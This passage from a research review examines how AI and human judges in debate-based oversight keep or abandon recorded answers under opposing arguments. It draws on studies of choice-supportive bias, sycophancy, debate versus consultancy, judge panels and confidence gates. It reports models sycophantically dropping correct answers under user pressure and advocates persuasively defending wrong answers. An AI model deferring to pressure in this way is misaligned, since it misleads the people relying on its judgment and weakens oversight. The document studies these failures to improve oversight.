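|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | +0.086 |
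| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −0.312 | −0.250 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

The larger Gemma model had almost ideal average confidence when it could see its answer, but it overreacted to opposition more than the smaller one did, by a factor of 3.40 with the answer hidden. Seeing its answer gave GPT-4o almost no protection against opposing advice. GPT-4o did have the bias, because without advice it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones, but opposing advice overwhelmed that bias. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, switched answers more often when the adviser agreed than when the adviser disagreed, so its results are of little use for understanding persuasion.

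### Wrong answers and other models' answers

A boost from merely seeing an answer should protect wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers tested an extreme case. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a question it always answered correctly on its own, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying its supposed earlier answer.

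That is reassuring for questions whose answers a model can easily check. Even so, Gemma kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though in some of those cases the adviser supported it. On a hard question, the model has less knowledge to counter the boost, so a recorded mistake would probably be harder to correct.

Another possible explanation was that Gemma gives more weight to text in the prompt than to information from its training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained all the evidence. The bias persisted. Gemma switched its answer 33.2% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 17.2% of the time when it was visible.

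The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then departed from that answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This change removes both the unearned confidence and the protection against opposing advice.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, whether or not the answers were correct. Presenting a model's answer as a user's brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The experiments did not test whether this changes how the model responds to opposition. But a judge who needs a more accurate confidence figure could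 get one this way and leave it out of the later conversation.

The bias also affects how models describe their choices. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had 19 models choose between two candidates and then interpret neutral facts about each. Most interpreted the facts more favourably for the candidate they had chosen. In a companion test of recall, larger models tended to show less bias than smaller ones from the same family. Small changes in the prompt, such as adding "to you", could make a large difference. Neutral facts have no single right interpretation, so the candidate test shows slanted reasoning rather than lost accuracy. A judge who slants evidence would still be worse at weighing later arguments.

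A recorded answer can even affect a model's answer to the next question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "yes" or "no" as a model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing. In all 22 open-weight models, the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" to the next question, although the conversation included no request for consistency. Removing a single pattern from each model's internal activity left at most 17% of the effect. In two models, a gentler version of the removal also changed answers to questions asked on their own. If a judge must decide several related points, starting a fresh conversation for each is a simpler precaution.

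### Side-by-side comparison as an alternative

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement to a language model. In one, the model commits to an answer and the user then objects, as in an ordinary chat. In the other, the model sees both answers together and judges which is better, instead of defending or retracting its own.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, writing out their reasoning. The researchers then selected questions on which another model had given a different answer. About half of the first answers to these questions were right, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the other model's answer was right. In the conversational version, the user's next message contained the other model's full reasoning. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt contained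 the question and both answers, and the model had to pick the more accurate one.

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often in conversation than side by side, though the difference was not clear for all of them. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% in conversation and 46.1% side by side. The table gives averages over all eight models, including some for shorter objections. The side-by-side averages and the break-even figures are calculated from the published rates. Break-even accuracy here covers only disputed questions on which one of the two answers is right.

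| How the model met the other answer | Loss rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |
| User's message with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 60% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| Answer alone, in formal wording | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |

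Side-by-side comparison reduced the loss rate by 14 points and the correction rate by 11. When half of the first answers were right, it raised accuracy over those answers by 12.3 points, compared with 10.6 for the reasoned message. This gap would be larger if more of the first answers were right. If 80% of the model's first answers on disputed questions were right and the rates stayed the same, the message would lower its accuracy by about 23 points and side-by-side comparison would lower it by about 14, so the model would do better to ignore the other answer.

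Most of the improvement seems to come from a higher threshold for accepting the other answer. Applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates gives a *d*′ of 0.54 for the reasoned message and 0.64 for side-by-side comparison, while the threshold rises by about a third of a standard deviation. With side-by-side comparison, the models were more reluctant to adopt the other answer but only slightly better at telling when they should. These figures are approximate because they use rates averaged over eight different models.

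Wording had a larger effect than the arrangement. Models adopted the suggested answer 84.5% of the time when told "The answer should be C", compared with 24.1% when a formal message gave the same answer. Neither message included reasons. Some models may have treated the blunt sentence as an instruction. The quality of the arguments also had some effect. When Kim and Khashabi had another model grade 319 pairs of arguments, the successful rebuttals were slightly better on average than the original reasoning, and the unsuccessful ones were worse.

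The comparison changed several things at once. In conversation, the opposing argument came from a user and came last, and the model's own answer appeared in its own turn. Findings by Yao and colleagues may help explain which of these differences matters. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but the habit of giving way appeared in every version they tested that had been further trained as an assistant. Models already deferred to claims in the prompt before that further training. Side-by-side comparison might therefore avoid the habit of giving way to users, but not the tendency to believe what the model reads.

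Debate already shows the judge both sides, so it may provide much of this benefit. A debate judge would be closer to the conversational case if it announced an answer and the losing side then raised objections in the role of a user. Kim and Khashabi's arguments also came from models trying to answer correctly, whereas one debater must defend a wrong answer and may do so more skilfully. The JUPE benchmark tests a separate technique, in which a model solves the question before judging a candidate answer.

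### What the recorded answer contains

Newer models yield to pressure much less often, at least when it is a single sentence. Huang and Zhang (*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, 2026) ran about 760,000 short conversations with eleven commercial models. Each contained a question, a recorded answer, one line from a user, and a request for a final answer. A matching conversation left out only the user's line, to separate the effect of pressure from the changes a model makes anyway. Most questions asked whether somebody in a short story had acted wrongly, and the researchers did not treat either verdict as correct.

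On these stories, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed its first recorded answer in only 2 of 24,000 conversations. When the researchers recorded an answer that the model had given in only a minority of its attempts at a question, it kept that answer in all but 17 of 2,200 conversations. Most of these records included the model's earlier reasoning, which may have helped it keep its answers. The questions had no agreed correct answer, so its steadiness could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. The objections were also only one line long, which makes them a much weaker test than a prepared argument.

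When a user said they were fairly confident that a less usual answer was wrong, nine of the ten other models became more likely to return to their usual one, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. The models did so almost regardless of what the user said. A single recorded answer may be a fluke, and a model that abandons it under pressure may only be returning to its normal view. Asking the model several times and recording the most common answer would make flukes rarer.

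A model could be argued out of even its usual answer when it was close to undecided. The same objection made Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, 91.7 points more likely to switch on the few stories where its attempts had been most divided, and 17.5 points more likely where all 21 attempts had agreed. Averages over many questions can therefore make a judge look steadier than it would be on the close cases that most need judging.

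The researchers recorded a minority answer in several forms, then asked the models again without any pressure. If the models had ignored the record, they would have returned to their usual answer 79% of the time. They did so about 42% of the time after a bare verdict and 31% after a verdict with reasons. But when a user objected to a model's usual answer, recorded reasons reduced the effect of the objection by only 3.1 points more than a bare verdict did. Text of similar length that only claimed careful thought gave much of the same protection. Reasons mostly made models keep an answer that nobody was challenging, which is of little use to a judge facing a misleading argument.

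Arithmetic puzzles with known answers show when switching is worthwhile. Each puzzle gave a rule for changing two numbers and asked whether one of them would be above or below a given value after many rounds. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. The difference was 51 points after subtracting the changes it made without an objection. It usually responded to the objection by recalculating. Under four of the six civil objections, it showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% without an objection. Of the replies with working, 85% to 94% reached the correct answer.

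Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when a user disagreed, by 16.5 points. When it showed no working, it switched answers 98% of the time. A judge that rechecks the question can benefit from an objection that would only mislead a judge that defers, but recording an answer does not by itself make a model recheck.

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.6 a full written calculation as its recorded answer. When the calculation was correct, objections made the model abandon it only 4 to 6 points more often than it otherwise would. When the record contained only the correct final number and verdict, the increase was 17 to 32 points. The researchers then introduced one mistake into the calculation and carried it through to a wrong conclusion. With this flawed calculation as its record, the model corrected itself less often than it did with only a wrong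 number, by 29 points after one kind of objection and 41 points after another.

Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the flawed calculation in 57% and 38% of replies to those objections, and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. The working gave it something to check, but also made a mistake look better supported. On a small set of new puzzles, the working no longer clearly protected right answers, but it still protected wrong ones. Haiku 4.5 became more likely to abandon both sound and flawed calculations when a user stated the opposite opinion. Recording the full working is therefore an uncertain defence, and its value depends on whether the model rechecks the working.

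### How the final question is asked

The kind of objection matters as much as the recorded answer. GPT-5 mini switched 38 points more often when a user confidently stated the opposite verdict, but only 5 points more often when the user said, "I don't think your answer is right." Haiku 4.5 switched 13 points more often in the first case and 22 in the second. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a judge that withstands one kind may fail against an opponent who uses the other.

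Huang and Zhang also varied how they asked for the final answer. Some prompts asked the model to restate its verdict freely, some asked a yes-or-no question, and others listed two labelled options. With a yes-or-no question, the effect of telling Haiku 4.5 that its answer was not right fell from 22 points to 4, even though nothing else about the disagreement had changed. The ranking of models under direct disputes also varied considerably with the format, but their ranking under opposing opinions was more stable.

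Under pressure, models often said "no" to yes-or-no questions more than consistency allows. A consistent judge says "yes" to exactly one of "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" On the arithmetic puzzles, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved the combined answers 13.5 points towards "no", and one stated with certainty moved them 19.5 points. Because of this shift, a model that had recorded "acceptable" might appear to hold firm when asked whether the action was wrong, and to give way when asked whether it was acceptable.

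Averaging the results from both versions reduces this bias, but doesn't remove all of it when a model already gives the same reply to one version every time. The order of the options can matter too. GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 16 points when restating its verdict freely, and the last by 23 points when answering yes or no. Asking a judge neutrally which of two debaters' answers is better supported, then asking again with the order reversed, would make such effects easier to detect.

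## Judges who recorded an answer before an AI debate

In most advice and pushback experiments, a judge records a first answer and then sees only the opposing view. In a debate, one advocate attacks the recorded answer while another defends it. Carro and colleagues had judges record an answer before a debate, using 507 people and eight language models as judges.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people have not followed closely, such as images of black holes and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably at supersonic speeds. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the supersonic example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger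 flights in the 1970s, and that it paid for exploratory research and gave up because the idea was not viable.

Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single Claude consultant, which might be defending either statement. Most then answered the same specific question again.

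The debaters did not know the judge's first answer, so they could not tailor their arguments to it. They also had to argue consistently with one of the general statements. For example, the debater who denied the ban had to argue as if supersonic airliners had never worked, and said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The consistency rule kept the two sides from coming to agree, but it may have made some wrong arguments easy to reject for people who knew about Concorde.

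### An opponent protects right answers

The rise in human accuracy mentioned earlier, from 41.3% to 57.6%, came from the 92 people who only judged a debate. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The appendix gives changed answers as shares of all judges, which can be converted into rates for judges who started right and those who started wrong. In the debate group, 4 of the 38 judges with a right first answer abandoned it (11%), and 19 of the 54 with a wrong one corrected it (35%). In the consultancy group, 18 of 41 abandoned a right answer (44%), and 16 of 39 corrected a wrong one (41%). The correction rates were similar, so debate did better almost entirely because judges kept more of their right answers. Both groups had recorded a first answer, so that doesn't explain the difference. The most likely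 cause is the presence of an opponent.

The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks. Its judges started below 50% because the researchers balanced the numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs, and wrote the false specific statements to fit the wrong beliefs. Random guessing would score about 50%, and with only 92 judges, 57.6% is not clearly better than that.

Two more groups judged debates in the same way before a discussion. One group of 127 people abandoned 11% of their right answers and corrected 34% of their wrong ones. The other, of 105 people, abandoned 26% and corrected 35%. Across all three groups, people abandoned 16% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly better than chance. The share of wrong answers corrected hardly varied between groups, but the share of right answers abandoned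 did, so the first group's 11% probably overstates how well people resist wrong arguments in a debate.

People with a mistaken general belief about the topic still learned. In the first group, they corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers, and people with the right belief corrected 6 of 18. These numbers are small, but people with the mistaken belief did not appear harder to correct.

Judges' average confidence rose from 58 to 68 after a debate and from 57 to 73 after a consultancy, but the consultancy did not make them more accurate. After a debate, judges who put their confidence at 85 or more were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, but they made up just over a quarter of the sample. Judges who had been less confident before the debate improved by about 4 points more than the others, though this could be chance.

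### A similar result on COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared debate with consultancy on a subject where people hold firmer views. It used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Judges recorded an answer and their confidence, took part in three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and answered again. They could question the models, which could cite sources.

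Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Calculations from the published breakdowns show that judges abandoned 15% of their right first answers in debates and 31% in consultancies. They corrected 45% of their wrong first answers in debates and 46% in consultancies. As in the later study, adding an opponent sharply reduced the share of right answers that judges abandoned and left the share of wrong answers they corrected about the same.

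These results also show that recording an answer gives judges little protection against a single skilled advocate. When a judge had recorded the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge switched in 71 of 140 sessions. Judges with mainstream views switched in 61% of these sessions, and sceptics in 39%. The judges did show some discernment, because they switched more often, in 75% of sessions, when they had started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer.

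The researchers did not randomly assign judges to debate or consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. Their accuracy before hearing any arguments was only about two points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing what they heard. Carro and colleagues avoided the practice effect by having each person judge only one session.

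In the COVID-19 debates, judges who recorded high confidence were less likely to correct a wrong answer, but no less likely to abandon a right one. When judges put their confidence at 70 or more, they abandoned 13.1% of right answers and corrected 33.3% of wrong ones. When they put it below 40, they abandoned 11.8% and corrected 61.5%. The group below 40 had only about 30 sessions, so these differences are uncertain. In consultancies, confidence did seem to protect right answers. The least confident group abandoned 40.7% of them, compared with 26.7% in the most confident group.

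The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

### The comparison that neither study made

Every judge in both studies recorded an answer before hearing any arguments. Some were still argued out of correct answers, so recording an answer first does not always prevent this. Neither study had a comparison group that went straight into the debate, so it is unclear how much recording an answer helped or harmed.

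Carro and colleagues' closest equivalent to a group that recorded no answer before the debate was 89 people who read a debate on one specific question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They had recorded no answer to the final question, and 58.4% got it right, compared with 57.6% in the first debate group. But the debate had not addressed the final question directly, and these people had recorded an answer to a related one, so the similar accuracy does not show that recording an answer made no difference.

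Neither study asked people the same question twice with no arguments in between, so the loss and correction rates include an unknown number of answers that people would have changed anyway.

### The same loss rate with opposite results

The eight model judges started from a very different position because many of the facts were probably in their training data. Without an assigned belief, the five commercial models answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything. The table compares these models with the people in the first debate group and the consultancy group. The loss rates, correction rates and break-even figures were calculated from the published results.

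| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after | Loss rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 10.5% | 35.2% | 77% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1.2% | 43.3% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 42.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 62.5% | 91% |
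| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6.4% | 29.6% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10.5% | 17.9% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 13.6% | 23.3% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned correct answers after a debate at the same rate as people did, but its accuracy fell by about 6 points while theirs rose by 16. The fall was just short of statistical significance (*p* = .068, meaning a change at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if debate had no effect). The evidence that its accuracy fell under consultancy was slightly stronger (*p* = .041).

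Much of the contrast between people and Claude comes from their starting accuracy. People started at 41.3%, well below their break-even accuracy of 77%, while Claude started at 85.3%, well above its own of 63%. If their starting accuracies had been swapped and their rates of correcting mistakes and abandoning correct answers had stayed the same, Claude would have gained about 6 points and people would have lost about 4. Those rates would probably change with the difficulty of the questions, but the calculation shows why the headline results cannot establish that people judge arguments better than Claude. People's higher correction rate is some evidence that they do, though Claude had only 28 mistakes to correct, and these may have been on harder questions.

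A judge that starts with high accuracy can still improve. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Claude and improved (*p* = .044), because it abandoned only 2 of 168 right answers and corrected 13 of 30 wrong ones. By the signal detection formulas, its discrimination, *d*′, was about 2.1, compared with 0.3 for Claude and 0.9 for the first group of people. These figures are rough because the counts are small, but the gap between the two models is wide. Among the models without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 showed a clear gain. The changes in GPT-4o and the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

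None of these judges is a leading model now. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, as in experiments where only the debaters can see a text. Their own debaters had no source hidden from the judge, so a well-informed judge had little to learn from them and could still switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Small models and the order of arguments

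All three small open-weight models became less accurate after debates, but only the drop in Google's Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was statistically clear. The order of the arguments accounts for much of the decline. The researchers showed the models each debate twice, once with the correct side's arguments first and once with them second. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side came first and 27.3% when it came second. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 74.4%, rose to 83.3% when the correct side came first and fell to 42.4% when it came second.

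These models favoured whichever side they read first, even after giving an initial answer. By contrast, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for the second speaker when that speaker could see and answer the first speaker's latest argument. In the 2026 debates, both sides wrote each round without seeing the other's new argument, so the order could be swapped without disrupting the exchange.

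A judge could use the same method as a defence, by reading each debate in both orders and keeping the answer recorded before the debate whenever the two verdicts disagree. The researchers did not test this rule. It would prevent many changes of answer that depend only on the order, but would also leave more wrong first answers uncorrected.

### Judges with an assigned belief

The commercial models made few mistakes for debate to correct. To create more, the researchers gave each model a right or wrong general belief in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and instructed it to respond "authentically" from that perspective.

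After the debate, a further prompt showed the model its first answer and told it to base its verdict only on that answer and the debate, not on its general knowledge. The model could change its mind if the debate gave "sufficiently strong reasons". This procedure combined commitment to an initial answer with an instruction to set a high threshold for accepting arguments.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the result depended on whether the assigned belief was true. Accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% among judges with the right belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% among those with the wrong one. Neither change was statistically clear on its own, but the same pattern appeared in later runs with panels of Claude judges. Judges with the wrong belief corrected only 13 of their 172 initial wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 26 initial right ones. Because the two groups changed in opposite directions,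 accuracy averaged over both fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 50.8%.

Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% among Claude judges assigned the right belief and raising it from 11% to 21% among those assigned the wrong one. A plausible reason is that one side in every debate argues for the assigned belief, so a judge looking for grounds to keep it can always find some, whereas a consultant argues for it only half the time.

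Choice-supportive bias may have contributed, since the debate prompt displayed the first answer. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude judges still moved towards their assigned beliefs in panels, where the prompts did not display the first answer.

GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its mistakes when it had no assigned belief, but only 6 of 165, or about 4%, when it was assigned a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less rigid, and its accuracy with a wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues warn that the two instructions conflict, so a judge that keeps a false belief may be following instructions rather than failing to recognize a strong argument. The results are therefore limited evidence about ordinary mistakes, but they do show that telling a judge to respect its earlier belief is dangerous when nobody knows whether that belief is true.

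Stated confidence did not help identify the errors. Claude judges in panels were 10 points more confident when their answer matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Those assigned a wrong belief were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. Keeping only the most confident verdicts improved accuracy among people, but here it would have selected mistakes.

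### Panels of judges

Several judges might be harder to talk out of a right answer than one judge. The researchers tested this by having judges vote after the debate, either independently or after discussing it with each other.

Voting worked better for people. The researchers sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate. The groups' majority answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Individual members' accuracy rose by only 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for the groups.

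A majority vote can enlarge the gain from a debate. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time before the debate and 60% after it, the accuracy of their majority rises from 35% to 65%. The majority gains more than the individuals do when debate moves the average judge from below one half to above it. For the same reason, voting makes things worse if the debate leaves most judges wrong.

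Discussion did not visibly improve judges' accuracy. After judging a debate, 127 people talked in small chat rooms for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Neither voting nor discussion clearly improved the accuracy of panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, in which two were assigned one belief and the third the other. With voting, accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and panels that talked freely ended at 50.0%. When panels had to agree on one answer, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Much of that drop may be due to the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree, which counted as a wrong answer.

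The outcome of the discussions depended mostly on how many judges held each answer. In the three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. Minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right changed their answers more often even though they had reported slightly more confidence.

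The wrong arguments may have been more persuasive. But the researchers also suggest that judges with a wrong belief may have held to their instructions more firmly. The difference between right and wrong minorities in the three-judge panels was also not statistically clear.

The pattern reversed when the researchers mixed five different models and gave the judges varied demographic profiles. In these panels of seven, minorities with the right answer gave in to the majority 11.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for minorities with the wrong answer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show which one helped.

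Mixing models is not a reliable remedy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that discussion among models of different abilities can lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. Their models discussed questions as a group, without a separate judge, so the finding applies more to panels than to debates between assigned advocates.

Results from panels that combined people and models also gave little reason to prefer discussion. In the group of 105, each person talked with two models, one assigned the right belief and one the wrong belief. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. The accuracy of the models assigned the right belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8% during the debate, but the discussion lowered it to 88.4%.

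## Weighing arguments against one's own confidence

The judges in these debates rated their confidence before hearing any arguments, but they had no rule for using that rating. In principle, it should determine how strong an opposing argument has to be before a judge switches answers. A judge who is 55% sure of an answer can reasonably switch in response to a fairly weak argument, while one who is 95% sure should switch only for a very strong one.

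### The rule, step by step

As defined earlier, an argument's strength is the chance of meeting an argument this good if its conclusion were true, divided by the chance if it were false. To apply the rule, the judge turns confidence in the first answer into odds and divides them by this ratio. The judge should switch if the result is less than one.

Suppose a judge is 80% sure of answer A. The advocate for the other answer, B, offers a counterexample to A that holds up when the judge checks it. The judge thinks an advocate would find such a counterexample 60% of the time if B were right and 10% of the time if B were wrong. The ratio of these two figures is six, so the odds in favor of A fall from 4:1 to 4:6. The judge is now 40% confident in A and should switch to B. If the advocate had instead given a fluent speech with nothing to check, the figures might be 90% and 75%. The ratio would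 be 1.2, and the judge would still be 77% confident in A.

An advocate's failure to produce a counterexample is also evidence. By the same estimates, an advocate for B would fail to produce one 40% of the time if B were right and 90% of the time if B were wrong. If none appears, the judge's confidence in A should rise from 80% to 90%.

An assigned advocate's support for B is not evidence for B, since the advocate would have argued for it either way. The content of the argument is also weaker evidence than it looks, because advocates choose what to present. Suppose a question has 20 independent pieces of evidence, each with a 30% chance of seeming to favour B if B is right and a 10% chance if B is wrong. A judge who picks one piece at random and finds that it favours B has a likelihood ratio of three in favour of B. But an advocate who searches all 20 will almost always find a favourable piece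 if B is right, and will find one 88% of the time if B is wrong, so the ratio for that same piece falls to about 1.14. An opponent in a debate can point to the evidence the advocate left out, but the judge in a consultancy has to allow for the omission unaided.

But judges rarely know these percentages and have to guess them from experience. The language models that overreacted to opposing advice did so even though the researchers had told them how accurate the adviser was.

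### A confidence gate

A simpler version of the rule uses only the judge's own confidence. The judge ignores all arguments when its confidence is high and listens to them otherwise. Suppose a judge answers 60 questions with high confidence, getting 90% right, and 40 with low confidence, getting 55% right. In both groups, hearing arguments makes the judge abandon 20% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones.

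| First answer | Questions | Right without arguments | Right after hearing arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 22 | 23 |
| All | 100 | 76 | 68 |

Hearing arguments on every question lowers the judge's score from 76 to 68. If the judge ignores arguments on the 60 questions where it is confident, it gets 54 of those and 23 of the rest right, for a score of 77. At these rates, arguments help only when the judge's accuracy without them is below 60%. They therefore do harm on the confident answers, where the judge is right 90% of the time, and help slightly on the rest.

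With the gate, the judge scores nine points higher than when it listens to every argument, but only one point higher than when it listens to none, so nearly all of the gate's benefit comes from blocking arguments. The gate also leaves six confident mistakes uncorrected, however strong the arguments against them. A less strict gate would let the judge hear arguments on confident answers too, but require them to be much stronger.

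The example assumes that the judge gives way as easily when confident as when unsure. A judge who already defends confident answers more firmly gains less from a gate. The example also assumes that the judge's confidence is a good guide to which answers are right. If the judge had been right 76% of the time in both groups, the gate would have scored about 73, which is worse than ignoring every argument.

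### How people use their confidence

People seem to weigh advice against their own confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, the students chose the missing panel of a pattern and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own, and finally saw an explanation and could revise again.

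In 206 trials, the AI's answer differed from the student's. Students who had given the lowest confidence rating adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, and those who had given the highest did so 35.9% of the time. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75), after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right. The researchers looked for this pattern only after running the experiment, and their sample of 27 students was small.

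The students may still have given their own answers too much weight. Alone, they solved 37.0% of the puzzles, and they read on screen that the AI was right about 76% of the time (a rough average for two AI systems, which scored 87.9% and 62.5%). On a typical puzzle, the AI's answer was more likely to be right than theirs, yet seeing it raised their accuracy only to 49.8%. Cohen and colleagues themselves warn that resisting advice when confident is not the same as resisting it when the advice is wrong.

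The explanations raised the students' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%. Judges who questioned a consultant in the debate experiments also became more confident without becoming more accurate. So a judge should use the confidence they recorded before seeing the arguments, which may have inflated any later figure.

### How models use theirs

Language models also act on something like confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen answer, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions again and let the models decline to answer. The models declined more often where their confidence had been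 low, and confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations the researchers tested, such as the question's subject.

To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers compared the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions where its confidence was high and low. When they added the difference to the model's activity on other questions, it declined fewer of them, and when they subtracted the difference, it declined more. This shows that confidence affects whether a model answers, but not how far confidence protects an answer from an argument, because nobody argued with the model in this experiment.

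A gate also needs a measure of confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model's stated confidence does not do this very well. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, state their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A confidence measure can be scored by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence scored between 51% and 68%, depending on the model, the questions and the rating scale. Confidence taken from the models' internal probabilities scored between 62% and 80%.

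Stated confidence generally predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. A gate that relied on stated confidence would therefore tend to protect the answers a model was already inclined to keep.

In the worked example, the judge's confidence scores 73% on this measure, counting ties as half. Suppose it scored 60% instead, with the judge still confident on 60 of the 100 questions and right on 76 overall. The judge would then be right on 67% of the low-confidence questions, which is above the break-even accuracy. The gate would get about 75 questions right, slightly fewer than if the judge ignored every argument. For the gate to do better than ignoring every argument, confidence would have to score above about 68%, the top of the range that Kumaran found for stated confidence.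 His models got only 29% to 65% of the questions right, though, and the scores might differ on easier questions.

### Confidence after an argument

The confidence that models report after hearing opposition is a poor warning that they have been misled. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) asked ten recent models open-ended questions about computer-generated images of things such as gear trains and stacks of blocks. The models gave an answer, a justification and a confidence rating from 0 to 1 for each image. In one condition, each model then saw three invented peers give the same contrary answer with the same justification.

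OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66% of its right answers in this condition, compared with 5% when the researchers only asked for a final answer. Its average confidence rose from 0.92 to 0.95. No model's average confidence moved by more than 0.08 in any condition. These averages combine answers that the models kept, abandoned and corrected, so increases for some answers could have offset decreases for others.

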